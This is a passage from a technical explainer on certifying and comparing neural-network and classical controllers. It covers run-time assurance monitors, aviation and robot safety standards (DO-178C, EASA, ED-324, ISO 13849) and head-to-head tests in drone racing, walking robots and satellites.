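The standard also requires designers to identify the conditions in which the system can protect the aircraft, and to use it only in those conditions. They make up the system's coverage, where some monitor can detect the problem and some recovery function can deal with it. Suppose the mobile robot's sensor has a range of 5 metres. At 5.9 m/s, the robot needs almost exactly 5 metres to stop on a dry floor. Any higher speed is outside the coverage, even if the brakes work perfectly, because the monitor can't detect an obstacle early enough.

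A monitor with several recovery functions needs a way to choose between them. For example, an aircraft might have to avoid the ground and another aircraft at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe an integrated system that looks for one manoeuvre to avoid both, but such systems are expensive to develop. A modular system deals with the most urgent danger first, and might cross the boundary of a no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground.

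ASTM expects the approach to let developers modify the complex function later with few changes to the approval. That would be a major advantage for neural networks, which developers often retrain.

### Bad data and false alarms

A monitor with a faulty sensor can be as wrong as the controller it supervises. If the robot's range sensor reads 0.3 m too far, the obstacle is 0.4 m away when the reading reaches 0.7 m, and the robot hits it at about 1.5 m/s. F3269 therefore requires the input manager to check data against known models of behaviour. For example, when the robot approaches a wall at 2 m/s, the reading should fall by 0.2 m every 0.1 s. This check catches a frozen sensor immediately but misses a constant error of 0.3 m, which would take a second, independent measurement to detect.

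Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database, according to AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that helped develop it. The system monitors its own subsystems and won't start a recovery if one has failed. This stops a faulty navigation unit from flying the aircraft into the ground, but leaves the pilot without its protection until the fault clears.

Computer faults are another danger. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup run in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the network, a crash can disable all three.

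False alarms are a practical problem because monitors make so many decisions. If a robot's monitor checks for danger ten times a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 wrongly reports danger, the robot stops for no reason about once every three hours. Waiting for three alarms in a row would prevent most of these stops, but it would also add 0.2 s of delay, and the robot would need another 0.4 m to stop. A monitor that is too cautious can also end up providing no protection because people turn it off. One pilot thought that a single false recovery by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to do this.

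### Machines that can't simply stop

A wheeled robot can stop and stay where it is, so braking is a natural backup. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a clear area instead. For a spacecraft near another, they use paths that loop around the other craft without thrust. In their simulation, the backup steers the spacecraft onto such a path while keeping it half a kilometre away.

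A walking humanoid is harder, because cutting its power makes it fall. In a common simplified model, its body is a point mass at a constant height h. To come to rest, the robot must place a foot

v√(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h = 0.9 m, it needs to step about 0.3 m ahead at 1 m/s. If a push raises its speed to 3 m/s, it needs to step 0.9 m ahead, which may be further than its legs can reach. Delay is also costly. While the robot stands on one foot, the distance from that foot to the place where it needs to step grows by about 39% every tenth of a second.

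The backup for a humanoid must therefore be a balance controller with working motors, sensors and power. It can bring the robot to a stand or a crouch, after which cutting the power may be safe. Hobbs and colleagues list several uses of run-time assurance for walking robots and exoskeletons, so the approach isn't ruled out. But a recoverable region for balance offers no protection if the motors lose power, and a falling robot may injure anyone nearby.

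### How much the network still matters

A Simplex system guarantees that the plant stays in the recoverable region whatever the network outputs, provided the assumptions about the model, sensors and timing hold. Like a safety layer, it doesn't guarantee that the plant will finish its task or settle at a target.

The network's quality also affects safety, because a real backup sometimes fails. Suppose the backup fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. It would then fail about once in a million hours if the network needs it once every 1,000 hours, but about once every 17 hours if the network needs it every minute. Hobbs and colleagues say that designers still need some confidence in the advanced controller, and F3269 warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed one.

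## What do aircraft and robot safety rules accept?

No civil aviation rule for large aircraft bans neural networks as such. Manufacturers have to show that dangerous failures are rare enough, and the established methods for doing this don't work well for trained weights. Robot rules have a similar structure, but they require lower reliability, and most robots can stop when something goes wrong.

### From severity to assurance level

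An aircraft manufacturer lists the ways each function could fail and rates the worst effect of each failure. On large passenger aircraft, the rating determines how rare the failure must be and the function's development assurance level (DAL). The DAL determines how many objectives the developers must meet under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software.

| Worst effect of failure | Highest probability per flight hour | DAL | DO-178C objectives | What the tests must exercise |
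|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | Every statement, every outcome of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition in a decision |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| Major: much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | Every statement |
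| Minor: slightly heavier workload | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | No coverage requirement |
| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 | No coverage requirement |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from old accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, which leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is less strict for small aircraft, and accepts 10⁻⁶ per hour and DAL C for a catastrophic failure in the lightest single-engine aeroplanes.

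Hardware can meet such a limit through redundancy. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Two copies of the same program don't help in this way, because they fail on the same inputs. Aviation therefore assigns no failure rate to software. The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to the failure condition as a whole, and developers justify their software by following a process that gets stricter as the DAL rises. Testing couldn't replace that process, because showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ would take hundreds of thousands of years.

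All of this depends on rating the failure's severity correctly. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed pilots would counter it within seconds.

### Why tracing fails for trained weights

At DAL C and above, developers using DO-178C trace every requirement to the source code that implements it, and trace the code back to the requirements to find any code that no requirement accounts for. They also derive tests from the requirements and check which parts of the code those tests never reach.

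The satellite's proportional-derivative law is easy to trace to its requirements. A requirement to settle without overshoot leads to a damping constant of 4 N m s per radian, and a reviewer can find that number in the code and check the calculation. InnoCube's network has about 11,000 weights, and no single weight implements a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned standard for machine learning in aviation, describes this as the gap in current certification, because the machine develops the low-level design and engineers can't trace it directly to what the function needs.

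Code coverage also stops being informative. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a single test case can exercise 100% of a neural network's code. The three-unit network from earlier breaks its limit at x = 0.5. Suppose its code loops over the units and checks whether each unit's input is positive. At x = 1, two of the inputs are positive and the third is zero, so this one test exercises every statement and both outcomes of the only decision. That satisfies even the DAL A coverage criterion, and the command at x = 1 is correct, so the test passes without revealing the violation at x = 0.5.

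Tracing still works for the code around the weights. For example, a line that limits the torque to 0.05 N m implements a requirement that anyone can read. The safety layers described earlier are also explicit formulas, so they fit the existing process much better than the network they correct.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), written jointly with the European standards body EUROCAE, set out what a new standard would need. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional development assurance isn't enough by itself for machine learning.

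### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to replace the missing trace with an approach it calls learning assurance. Developers must justify the data and the training process as well as the finished model. They define the range of conditions in which the network will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and test the network on independent data. They must also show that the trained network performs no worse after it is converted to run on the aircraft. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, forming a W-shaped process.

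One of EASA's objectives is to establish quantifiable bounds on how well the network generalises. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that testing alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests covers every possible input, and presents formal verification as a response. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods and run-time monitors among the techniques EASA is exploring as acceptable evidence, so a verified network could have an advantage. However, the proofs described earlier usually cover a small region of states, and EASA expects evidence for the whole range of operating conditions.

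EASA also classifies systems by how much they do without a human. At Level 1 the AI assists a human, and at Level 2 it can act automatically under human oversight. Level 3, advanced automation, covers systems that operate with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific regulators in September that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and that the human's role has to be realistic in abnormal situations. A network that sends stabilising commands to an aircraft 50 times a second is a difficult case, because a pilot can oversee the flight but can't judge individual commands.

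The strictest limit in EASA's guidance, quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, is that EASA will initially accept only applications whose learned parts contain no items at DAL A or B. They add that the guidance covers only networks trained offline by supervised learning. Both limits date from Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024. A flight controller whose failure could cause a crash is normally DAL A, so the first limit excludes the most critical use of neural network controllers on an airliner. The second excludes reinforcement learning, which InnoCube's developers and many robot makers use to train their controllers.

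EASA describes Issue 02 of the concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. The paper isn't law, but EASA allows its staff to refer to it in individual certification projects, and has said that it already applies its concept papers this way, through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager later said an AI traffic detection system, which looks for other aircraft but doesn't fly the plane, could be certified in early 2026.

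Two newer documents extend the framework:

- **NPA 2025-07**, from November 2025, is EASA's first formal proposal for AI rules. It covers Levels 1 and 2, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says that it includes supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, EASA still had to respond to them, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and a second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.
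- **Proposed Issue 03** of the concept paper, from June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and Level 3. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August and plans further consolidation, so it doesn't bind anyone either.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of Issue 03, reports that a system that makes operations safer overall could also qualify for an assurance level one step lower than its criticality would otherwise require. The reduction wouldn't apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, so it wouldn't help a network whose failure could bring down an airliner.

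### A standard that isn't finished

Regulators usually rely on industry standards for the details. For machine learning in aviation, the main candidate is ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983. The August 2025 draft covered models that are trained on labelled examples and don't change afterwards, up to DAL C. If the hazard assessment requires a higher level, developers can't use the standard. SAE International and EUROCAE left reinforcement learning for a second issue of the standard.

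They planned to publish the first issue in June 2026, after a ballot that drew about 1,800 comments, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. It also listed a report on reinforcement learning, due in June 2027, which will analyse what the standard lacks. A standard that fills those gaps will presumably take longer.

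The restriction to supervised learning concerns only how a network was trained. A controller trained to copy the commands of an MPC scheme falls within the draft's scope if its DAL is low enough, but a network with identical weights that was trained by reinforcement learning doesn't. The restriction makes some sense because much of the evidence concerns the quality of the training data, and reinforcement learning generates its data during training. But it also gives developers an odd incentive, because they could train a controller by reinforcement learning and then train a second network to copy it, which would be supervised learning. They would still have to explain why the first controller's commands were the right ones to copy.

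ED-324 treats the model and the data processing around it as one unit, so that the rest of the aircraft's development can follow existing standards. SAE International and EUROCAE say that a deployed model is simply software, either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also say that safety in machine learning amounts to performance at set thresholds with accepted errors. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless the requirements specify how many errors are acceptable. For a controller, meeting such requirements is a much weaker guarantee than a limit that always holds.

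### Case by case in the United States

The FAA started with specific applications instead of general guidance. Under its 2024 roadmap, it keeps the existing certification process where it works and resolves new questions in "issue papers" on individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the roadmap begins with low-criticality functions, such as advice at DAL D, and suggests gaining early experience on drones, cargo flights and experimental aircraft. The roadmap also separates "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service, and the first approvals are for learned systems.

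The best-documented case is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. A compact neural network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins chose a DAL D function so that the company and the FAA could work out what evidence to require without much risk. Collins described the network, the operating conditions, the training data and the test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can meet the regulations.

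This is a precedent for using a neural network in a certified aircraft, but it has little bearing on control, because bad altitude advice wastes fuel and a pilot has minutes to reject it. The two agencies may come to agree on harder cases. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reports that their leaders will regularly review certification pathways and flight deck automation.

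### Can a monitor lower the required level?

A neural network that commands an airliner's control surfaces on its own would need DAL A. But if an independent monitor and a classical backup can catch any dangerous command, a crash requires both the network and the monitoring system to fail. When a catastrophic failure needs errors in two independent parts, ARP4754, the industry's guideline for developing aircraft systems, lets designers develop one part to DAL A and the other to DAL C, or both to DAL B.

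The first option, which looks promising, assigns DAL A under DO-178C to the monitor, the switch and the backup, and DAL C to the network. The draft ED-324 covers a DAL C network if it was trained with supervised learning. DAL C is still more than ASTM F3269 requires, because F3269 sets no assurance level for the monitored function.

The parts have to be independent, though. A monitor isn't independent if it reads the same faulty sensor as the network, or if its designers misunderstood the same requirement as the network's designers. It is also uncertain whether EASA would accept the argument. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction simply because a learned component is part of a larger system. An independent monitor is a better reason for a reduction, but a manufacturer would need to settle the question with EASA before building an aircraft that relies on it.

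If EASA accepts the argument, engineers who retrain the network would have to repeat only the DAL C work.

### Functional safety for robots

Robot makers rate safety functions instead of the whole control system. A safety function is a protective action, such as stopping the arm when someone opens a gate. Functional safety is the discipline of making sure these functions work when needed.

ISO 13849 grades safety functions in machinery from performance level a to e. The designer chooses the required level based on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the hazard. Level d is required if the injury could be serious and people are often nearby but can usually avoid it. This level allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508, the general standard behind many others, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and SIL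 2 covers the same range as level d.

Level d is common for robot arms, often with two channels so that no single fault disables the function. It is far less strict than the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹. If 10,000 robots each run for 4,000 hours a year, level d allows 4 to 40 dangerous failures in their combined 40 million hours. Most of these would hurt nobody, because someone would also have to be in the robot's way before the fault was discovered.

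As in aviation, these rates cover random hardware faults, and the standards deal with software errors through the development process. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. A developer can still use it but has to justify the choice. A more specific standard on functional safety and AI, ISO 22440, was a draft in June, according to ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

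### Keeping the learned part outside

Robot makers mostly keep learned software out of the safety functions. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, makes this practical because it doesn't require the software that plans the robot's motion to be a safety function. Its 2025 edition states functional safety requirements more explicitly than the previous one and includes the rules for robots that share a space with people.

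ABB's SafeMove and the safety system in Universal Robots' arms both monitor the arm separately from the main controller, which accepts target positions from any program, including a neural network. The safety system measures the joints, calculates the arm's position and speed, and stops the arm if it exceeds limits that an engineer has configured. The network cannot change these limits, so the assessor can certify the safety system without examining the network's weights.

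If the limit is 0.25 m/s while a person is nearby and the network commands 0.4 m/s, the arm stops shortly after it passes 0.25 m/s. This is a Simplex system with the simplest possible backup, which is to stop. A mobile robot can do the same with a safety-rated laser scanner that triggers the brakes when anything enters a set zone.

The separation protects only against hazards that the safety system can measure. A speed limit that is safe for an empty gripper may be dangerous if the gripper holds a knife, and the safety system doesn't detect the difference. Engineers have to consider this in the risk assessment for each job, and that assessment is much harder for a general-purpose robot that picks up many different objects.

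### Robots that have to balance

A humanoid needs active control to stop safely. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting power at once (a category 0 stop), stopping under control and then cutting power (category 1), and stopping with the power left on (category 2). An industrial arm's emergency stop uses one of the first two. Cutting power at once would make a standing humanoid fall, so it needs a category 1 stop, with its balance controller working until the power goes off.

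If that controller is a neural network, the safety function now includes the learned part. Makers could certify a classical balance controller as the backup, or try to justify the network to the required level. They can also keep people outside an exclusion zone. A robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone at least 1.7 metres away when it topples, so the zone has to extend further than that. In 2025, Agility Robotics added a safety controller and a category 1 stop to its humanoid, Digit, which at the time still worked in areas separated from people.

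ISO 25785-1, now in preparation, is intended for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Until it is published, manufacturers have to build their own safety argument from general machinery standards. Even if they succeed, customers and assessors have no agreed list of requirements to check the argument against.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It permits safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, but an independent assessment organisation, known as a notified body, has to approve them. For many other machines, the manufacturer can declare conformity itself. The regulation also requires self-evolving control systems to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and to record data on safety-related decisions.

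If a separate system keeps people safe, a network that only plans an arm's motion doesn't perform a safety function, so it doesn't trigger the mandatory assessment. This gives manufacturers another reason to keep the network separate from the safety system. It is unclear, however, which systems count as "self-evolving". The term may cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or it may also cover networks with fixed weights, because machine learning produced their behaviour.

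When a forklift uses AI to spot people and trigger its emergency brake, the learned part performs the safety function. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine such a forklift failing to recognise a worker and never braking. A monitor that checks the brakes wouldn't help, because it doesn't detect people. An ordinary laser scanner could detect the worker, but it would also stop the forklift for boxes.

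A May 2026 change took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the Machinery Regulation instead. The trade union officials Ståhl and Romani object to the change, arguing that technical standards can't fill the gap in the meantime because they can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. The Machinery Regulation's own requirements still apply from January 2027, so the gap is in the AI Act's additional safeguards.

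### Forbidden, unsettled or allowed

A missing standard is easy to mistake for a prohibition. The table separates the two for some typical cases as of late 2026.

| Learned function | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner controller that keeps learning in flight | Not accepted for now | EASA's Issue 02, the FAA's first approvals and the draft ED-324 all assume fixed weights |
| DAL A or B network on an airliner in Europe | Not accepted for now | EASA's stated policy in Issue 02, which isn't law |
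| Flight controller from reinforcement learning, DAL C or D | No accepted means of compliance | Issue 03 is a proposal, and ED-324 leaves the method for later |
| Supervised network with fixed weights, DAL C | Possible through a project-specific agreement | ED-324 is still a draft |
| Altitude advice at DAL D in the United States | Allowed | The FAA has approved a means of compliance for one such function |
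| Arm motion from a network, with a certified safety system | Allowed with a monitor | The network performs no safety function |
| Learned detection of people as a machine's safety function in the EU | Allowed with independent approval from January 2027 if "self-evolving" | The manufacturer still has to show that it is reliable enough |
| Learned balance control close to people | No dedicated standard | ISO 25785-1 is in preparation |

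The flights of the X-62, the F-16s with AI agents and InnoCube are weak evidence that civil aviation rules would accept neural network controllers. None of these craft needed civil certification as an airliner, so their operators could accept risks that an airline can't.

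## How do the two kinds of controller compare in practice?

We need head-to-head tests to learn which controller does its job better, because a guarantee doesn't show this. The most detailed tests come from drone racing. A racing drone flies through a series of gates near the limit of its motors, so even a small error can cause a crash.

### Racing drones

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero et al., 2023) compares three drone controllers on the same track. Two are classical, and the third is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The first classical controller, trajectory tracking, computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then uses MPC to follow it. The second, contouring control, also follows a path, but its MPC scheme chooses the speed along the path during the flight. All three controllers relied on the same simple model of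 the drone.

In simulation, each controller started from 50 different positions. One simulator used the simple model with random changes in thrust and drag, and another had more realistic aerodynamics. Both included a 40-millisecond delay. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful runs.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
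| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The fastest possible flight is fragile because it uses all the available thrust, which leaves none for corrections. Suppose the plan requires the motors to accelerate the drone at 30 m/s², but a weak battery reduces that by 5%. After one second the drone is 0.75 metres from where it should be, so a drone meant to pass through the centre of a 1.5-metre gate would hit the frame.

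Classical controllers can avoid this by flying more slowly. In earlier work, trajectory tracking with a lower thrust limit completed every real flight, at 6.12 seconds per lap. The network was about 13% faster but failed in 15% of real runs. It later completed all 15 laps on a more powerful drone, including three with an old battery that lost a lot of voltage.

Song and colleagues also investigated why the network did better. They first trained a network to follow the same planned flight as the MPC scheme, with the same cost function. The network followed the plan less accurately than MPC, so reinforcement learning was the worse optimiser when the goal was the same. Both controllers failed in the realistic simulator.

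They then used the same learning algorithm with a different goal. At each step the reward was

(old distance to the next gate) − (new distance) − 0.01 × (turning rate),

with 10 points subtracted for a collision and 10 added for finishing. The resulting network passed every gate in the realistic simulator, even without random variations during training. A tracking controller that drifts half a metre off its path steers back towards the path, even when flying straight to the gate would be safer. The new reward doesn't refer to a path at all. Standard optimal control methods can't optimise it, because they need a simpler objective that they can solve in real time.

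*Race to Recovery* (2026) describes a similar case in the car racing simulator Gran Turismo, where a network achieved superhuman lap times. The network was rewarded for progress along the track and penalized for hitting walls, which is essentially the goal of contouring control without the separate planner. The paper calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach for vehicles at the limit of handling.

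But classical racing controllers have also improved. According to *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025), contouring control and its newer variant MPCC++ have lap times comparable to those of learned controllers and are more consistent over repeated real flights. The failure rates in Song and colleagues' study therefore apply to the versions they tested, and may greatly overstate how often current MPC fails.

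### Racing against people

Song and colleagues' network beat three professional pilots in June 2022, but it relied on a motion capture system in the arena to measure the drone's position. Swift, the drone that Kaufmann and colleagues described in 2023, used its own cameras and motion sensors instead. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swift won several heats against champion pilots in 2022 and set the fastest time.

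Bahnam and colleagues raced their own drone in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, at an event that others organised. The drone had one forward-looking camera and no outside help with its position. It won a knockout tournament against three human world champions, with a best time of 16.56 seconds for two laps through 11 gates and a top speed of about 100 km/h. None of the three recorded a finishing time against it, and in the final the drone didn't record one either. But it was clearly fast, as the best human time elsewhere in the tournament was 19.14 seconds.

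The team trained several networks for the event and found that the faster ones were less reliable:

- The network that won the separate time trial completed five of its seven flights. Both crashes happened because the accelerometer reached its maximum reading, which corrupted the estimate of the drone's position.
- The most reliable network completed 38 of 43 flights, but took about 23 seconds instead of 16 or 17.

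The engineers fixed the accelerometer problem with classical methods. When the sensor saturated, the software instead used accelerations predicted by a physical model of the drone. The next three flights all succeeded, although a drone with a 50% success rate would have a one in eight chance of doing the same.

In simulation, the networks succeeded about 90% of the time when the drone's parameters varied by up to 30%. Simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator didn't reproduce errors in the vision system. The drone could not avoid other drones, and in a race with four drones on the track, it flew into one and came third.

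*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes an entry with separate planning and control modules that reached 43.2 km/h in the time trial. The two drones also used different vision software, so their results don't isolate the effect of the controller. In *On Your Own* (2025), a human pilot beat the autonomous drone with a time of 5.04 seconds to its 5.60.

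### Giving both sides the same chance

A classical controller can lose a comparison because nobody tuned it properly. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, found that earlier drone studies often trained the network for the task but compared it with a classical controller tuned by hand for hovering. Many also left out the classical controller's feedforward terms, which use information about the upcoming path.

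Kunapuli and colleagues corrected this when they compared a network with a geometric controller, which consists of two proportional-derivative loops, one for position and one for orientation. Both controllers had the same objective, the same practice paths and the same ten upcoming points on the path. In 1,000 simulated trials on curved paths, the average position error was 0.119 metres for the network and 0.158 metres for the geometric controller.

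The averages don't show that the network recovered faster from a large initial error but then stayed slightly off the path, whereas the classical controller's error went to zero. Which one is better therefore depends on the task. When a drone with an arm had 1.09 seconds to reach a thrown ball, the network caught every ball and the classical controller caught 37%. With 1.99 seconds, the network caught 99% and the classical controller 97%.

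The small leftover error arises because training makes the network's thrust at the target only approximately right. Suppose that at the target height the thrust is 0.1 N less than the drone's weight. If the thrust rises by 10 N for every metre the drone sinks, the drone settles one centimetre too low. A classical law can include the weight as an explicit term, so its thrust at the target is exactly right if the mass it uses is correct.

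The simulator also has to include the effects that matter. Kunapuli and colleagues trained one network without modelling the time motors take to change speed, then tested it with realistic motors. The network's position error was 0.856 metres, compared with 0.234 metres for a classical controller tuned under the same simplification. The network had probably learned to switch the motors rapidly between extremes, which real motors can't do. A network trained with realistic motors had an error of 0.164 metres, slightly better than the classical controller's 0.183 metres.

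These trials were all in simulation, but they explain why learning does well on drones only under certain conditions. Air flow around a fast drone is hard to model accurately, but developers can vary the simulated drag and thrust and train the controller to find commands that work across the whole range. If they omit an effect from the simulation, the controller may learn commands that depend on its absence.

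Tuning can change how classical controllers rank against each other. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (Dao, Nguyen and Le, 2026) compared four of them before and after trying twelve candidate settings for each. Sliding-mode control moved from last place to first. It stayed first in 50 new simulated conditions, though its lead there depended on searching a wider range of values for one setting. A network's win over a PID loop with default settings is therefore weak evidence that networks control drones better.

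Dao and colleagues also measured how long their MPC schemes took to compute commands and replayed those delays in the simulation. Three of four MPC configurations failed with the delays from a desktop computer, and all four failed with the delays from a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer. Limiting the solver to 100 iterations eliminated all missed deadlines.

A network doesn't have this problem, because it performs the same calculation every time. Bahnam and colleagues' network has three layers of 64 units, so it needs only around 10,000 multiplications per command, and it ran 500 times a second on the drone's flight controller. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) adds that MPC can often plan only a short way ahead because it needs so much computation. Training happens before the flight, so it can take the whole race into account.

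### Walking on rough ground

Legged robots are harder to model than drones because their feet repeatedly hit and leave the ground. A four-legged robot has 16 possible combinations of feet on and off the ground at any moment, and about a trillion sequences of these combinations over ten time steps. To avoid searching through these sequences, MPC designers usually fix the order and timing of the footsteps in advance and let the solver choose the forces.

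Rough ground disrupts that schedule. If a foot is moving down at 0.5 m/s and the ground is 5 centimetres higher than expected, the foot lands 0.1 seconds early. Until the controller detects the contact, it plans as if there were no force on that foot. According to *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), MPC achieves robust walking on flat ground, and versions with cameras or other terrain sensors can cross complex ground, but these methods depend on accurate estimates of the robot's position and on gaits designed by hand.

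Reinforcement learning doesn't need a schedule of contacts. The simulator computes what happens when a foot lands early, and training rewards responses that keep the robot walking. *CTBC* (2025) credits Hwangbo and colleagues with introducing the approach for legged robots in 2019 and lists several later milestones. One controller crossed hills and steps using only the robot's internal sensors, and the two-legged robot Cassie climbed real stairs without seeing them. Another walking controller, trained in 20 minutes, worked on a real robot without further training.

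These demonstrations are impressive, but they don't show how MPC would have done on the same stairs. *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors* (2025) reports a more direct test on a simulated six-legged robot. The researchers suddenly changed the robot's velocity, as a push would, and increased the change until the robot lost control. They tested several networks and an MPC controller whose step height, body height and gait they had tuned. The controllers tolerated pushes of different sizes. All the controllers were blind to the terrain, so the test doesn't cover MPC schemes that choose footholds from a map.

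Robot demonstrations strongly support using learned controllers on rough ground, but there are fewer controlled comparisons than for racing drones.

### Learned controllers in aircraft

NASA began flying neural networks on a modified F-15 fighter more than 20 years ago. Its Intelligent Flight Control System was meant to help pilots keep control after damage, such as the loss of a control surface, when the equations behind the normal control law no longer described the aircraft.

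For the first flights, in 2003, engineers trained the network on wind tunnel data and sent its outputs only to recording instruments. In 2005 a second version took 31 inputs and adjusted the main flight computer's commands to reduce the difference between the aircraft's motion and a reference model. This network kept learning in flight, but only while the aircraft was stable. The classical flight computer remained in place, so the flights tested a correction to a classical controller, not a replacement for one.

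Learned agents had more control over the X-62A, the modified F-16 described earlier. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began flying the aircraft with them in December 2022, and in September 2023 the agents flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, though DARPA said they didn't need to during the dogfights. Over 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The flights show that a learned controller can fly a fighter under close supervision, but they didn't compare the agents with a classical autopilot, and DARPA didn't announce who won the dogfights.

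### Two tests in space

Both kinds of controller have been tested in orbit on the same satellite, InnoCube. Djebko and colleagues first used a neural network to rotate the satellite on 30 October 2025. In December they tested the final network and the satellite's default proportional-derivative controller on the same two lists of manoeuvres. A manoeuvre succeeded if the satellite stayed within 1° of its target on every axis for at least 15 seconds.

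| Manoeuvres | Network | Proportional-derivative law | Tolerance at which the law always succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, mostly the same turn | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1.8° |
| Six different turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2.0° |

The network succeeded even though the reaction wheels had problems that the simulation didn't include. They sometimes took up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on, and at low speeds they occasionally didn't respond to commands. This probably slowed the network, which took 44 to 96 seconds to settle in the first list, compared with 14 to 38 in simulation. The safety monitor never intervened.

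Thirteen successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. The comparison with the default law is also somewhat unfair, because engineers designed that law for a mission that needed an accuracy of only 17°, and nobody retuned it after launch. A carefully tuned classical law might have done as well. Djebko and colleagues present the default law's results as a reference for the satellite's normal behaviour, not as a test of which controller is better. Both controllers also relied on gyroscopes alone, so the test couldn't detect pointing errors caused by gyroscope drift.

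The result was the opposite on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that uses fans to fly inside the International Space Station. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer…* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on 27 May 2025 in which a neural network replaced the robot's standard controller. The robot completed eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes, including undocking, 20° rotations and half-metre moves.

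The first attempt to dock failed, possibly because the robot had misjudged its position. When the error exceeded a set threshold, the software switched back to the standard controller, which held the robot still. A second attempt succeeded. In simulation and on the ground, the network met Astrobee's criteria for success but was less precise than the standard controller, with more sideways drift and larger orientation errors. Chapin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared data from the undocking in orbit with an ideal simulation of the standard controller.

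The quality of the classical controller may explain much of the difference between these two tests. Astrobee's standard controller was built for precise flight around the station, whereas InnoCube's only had to point an antenna or a reflector in roughly the right direction. Both machines also have well-understood dynamics. Short equations describe how a rigid body turns under known torques, so an engineer can write down most of what a network could learn in training.

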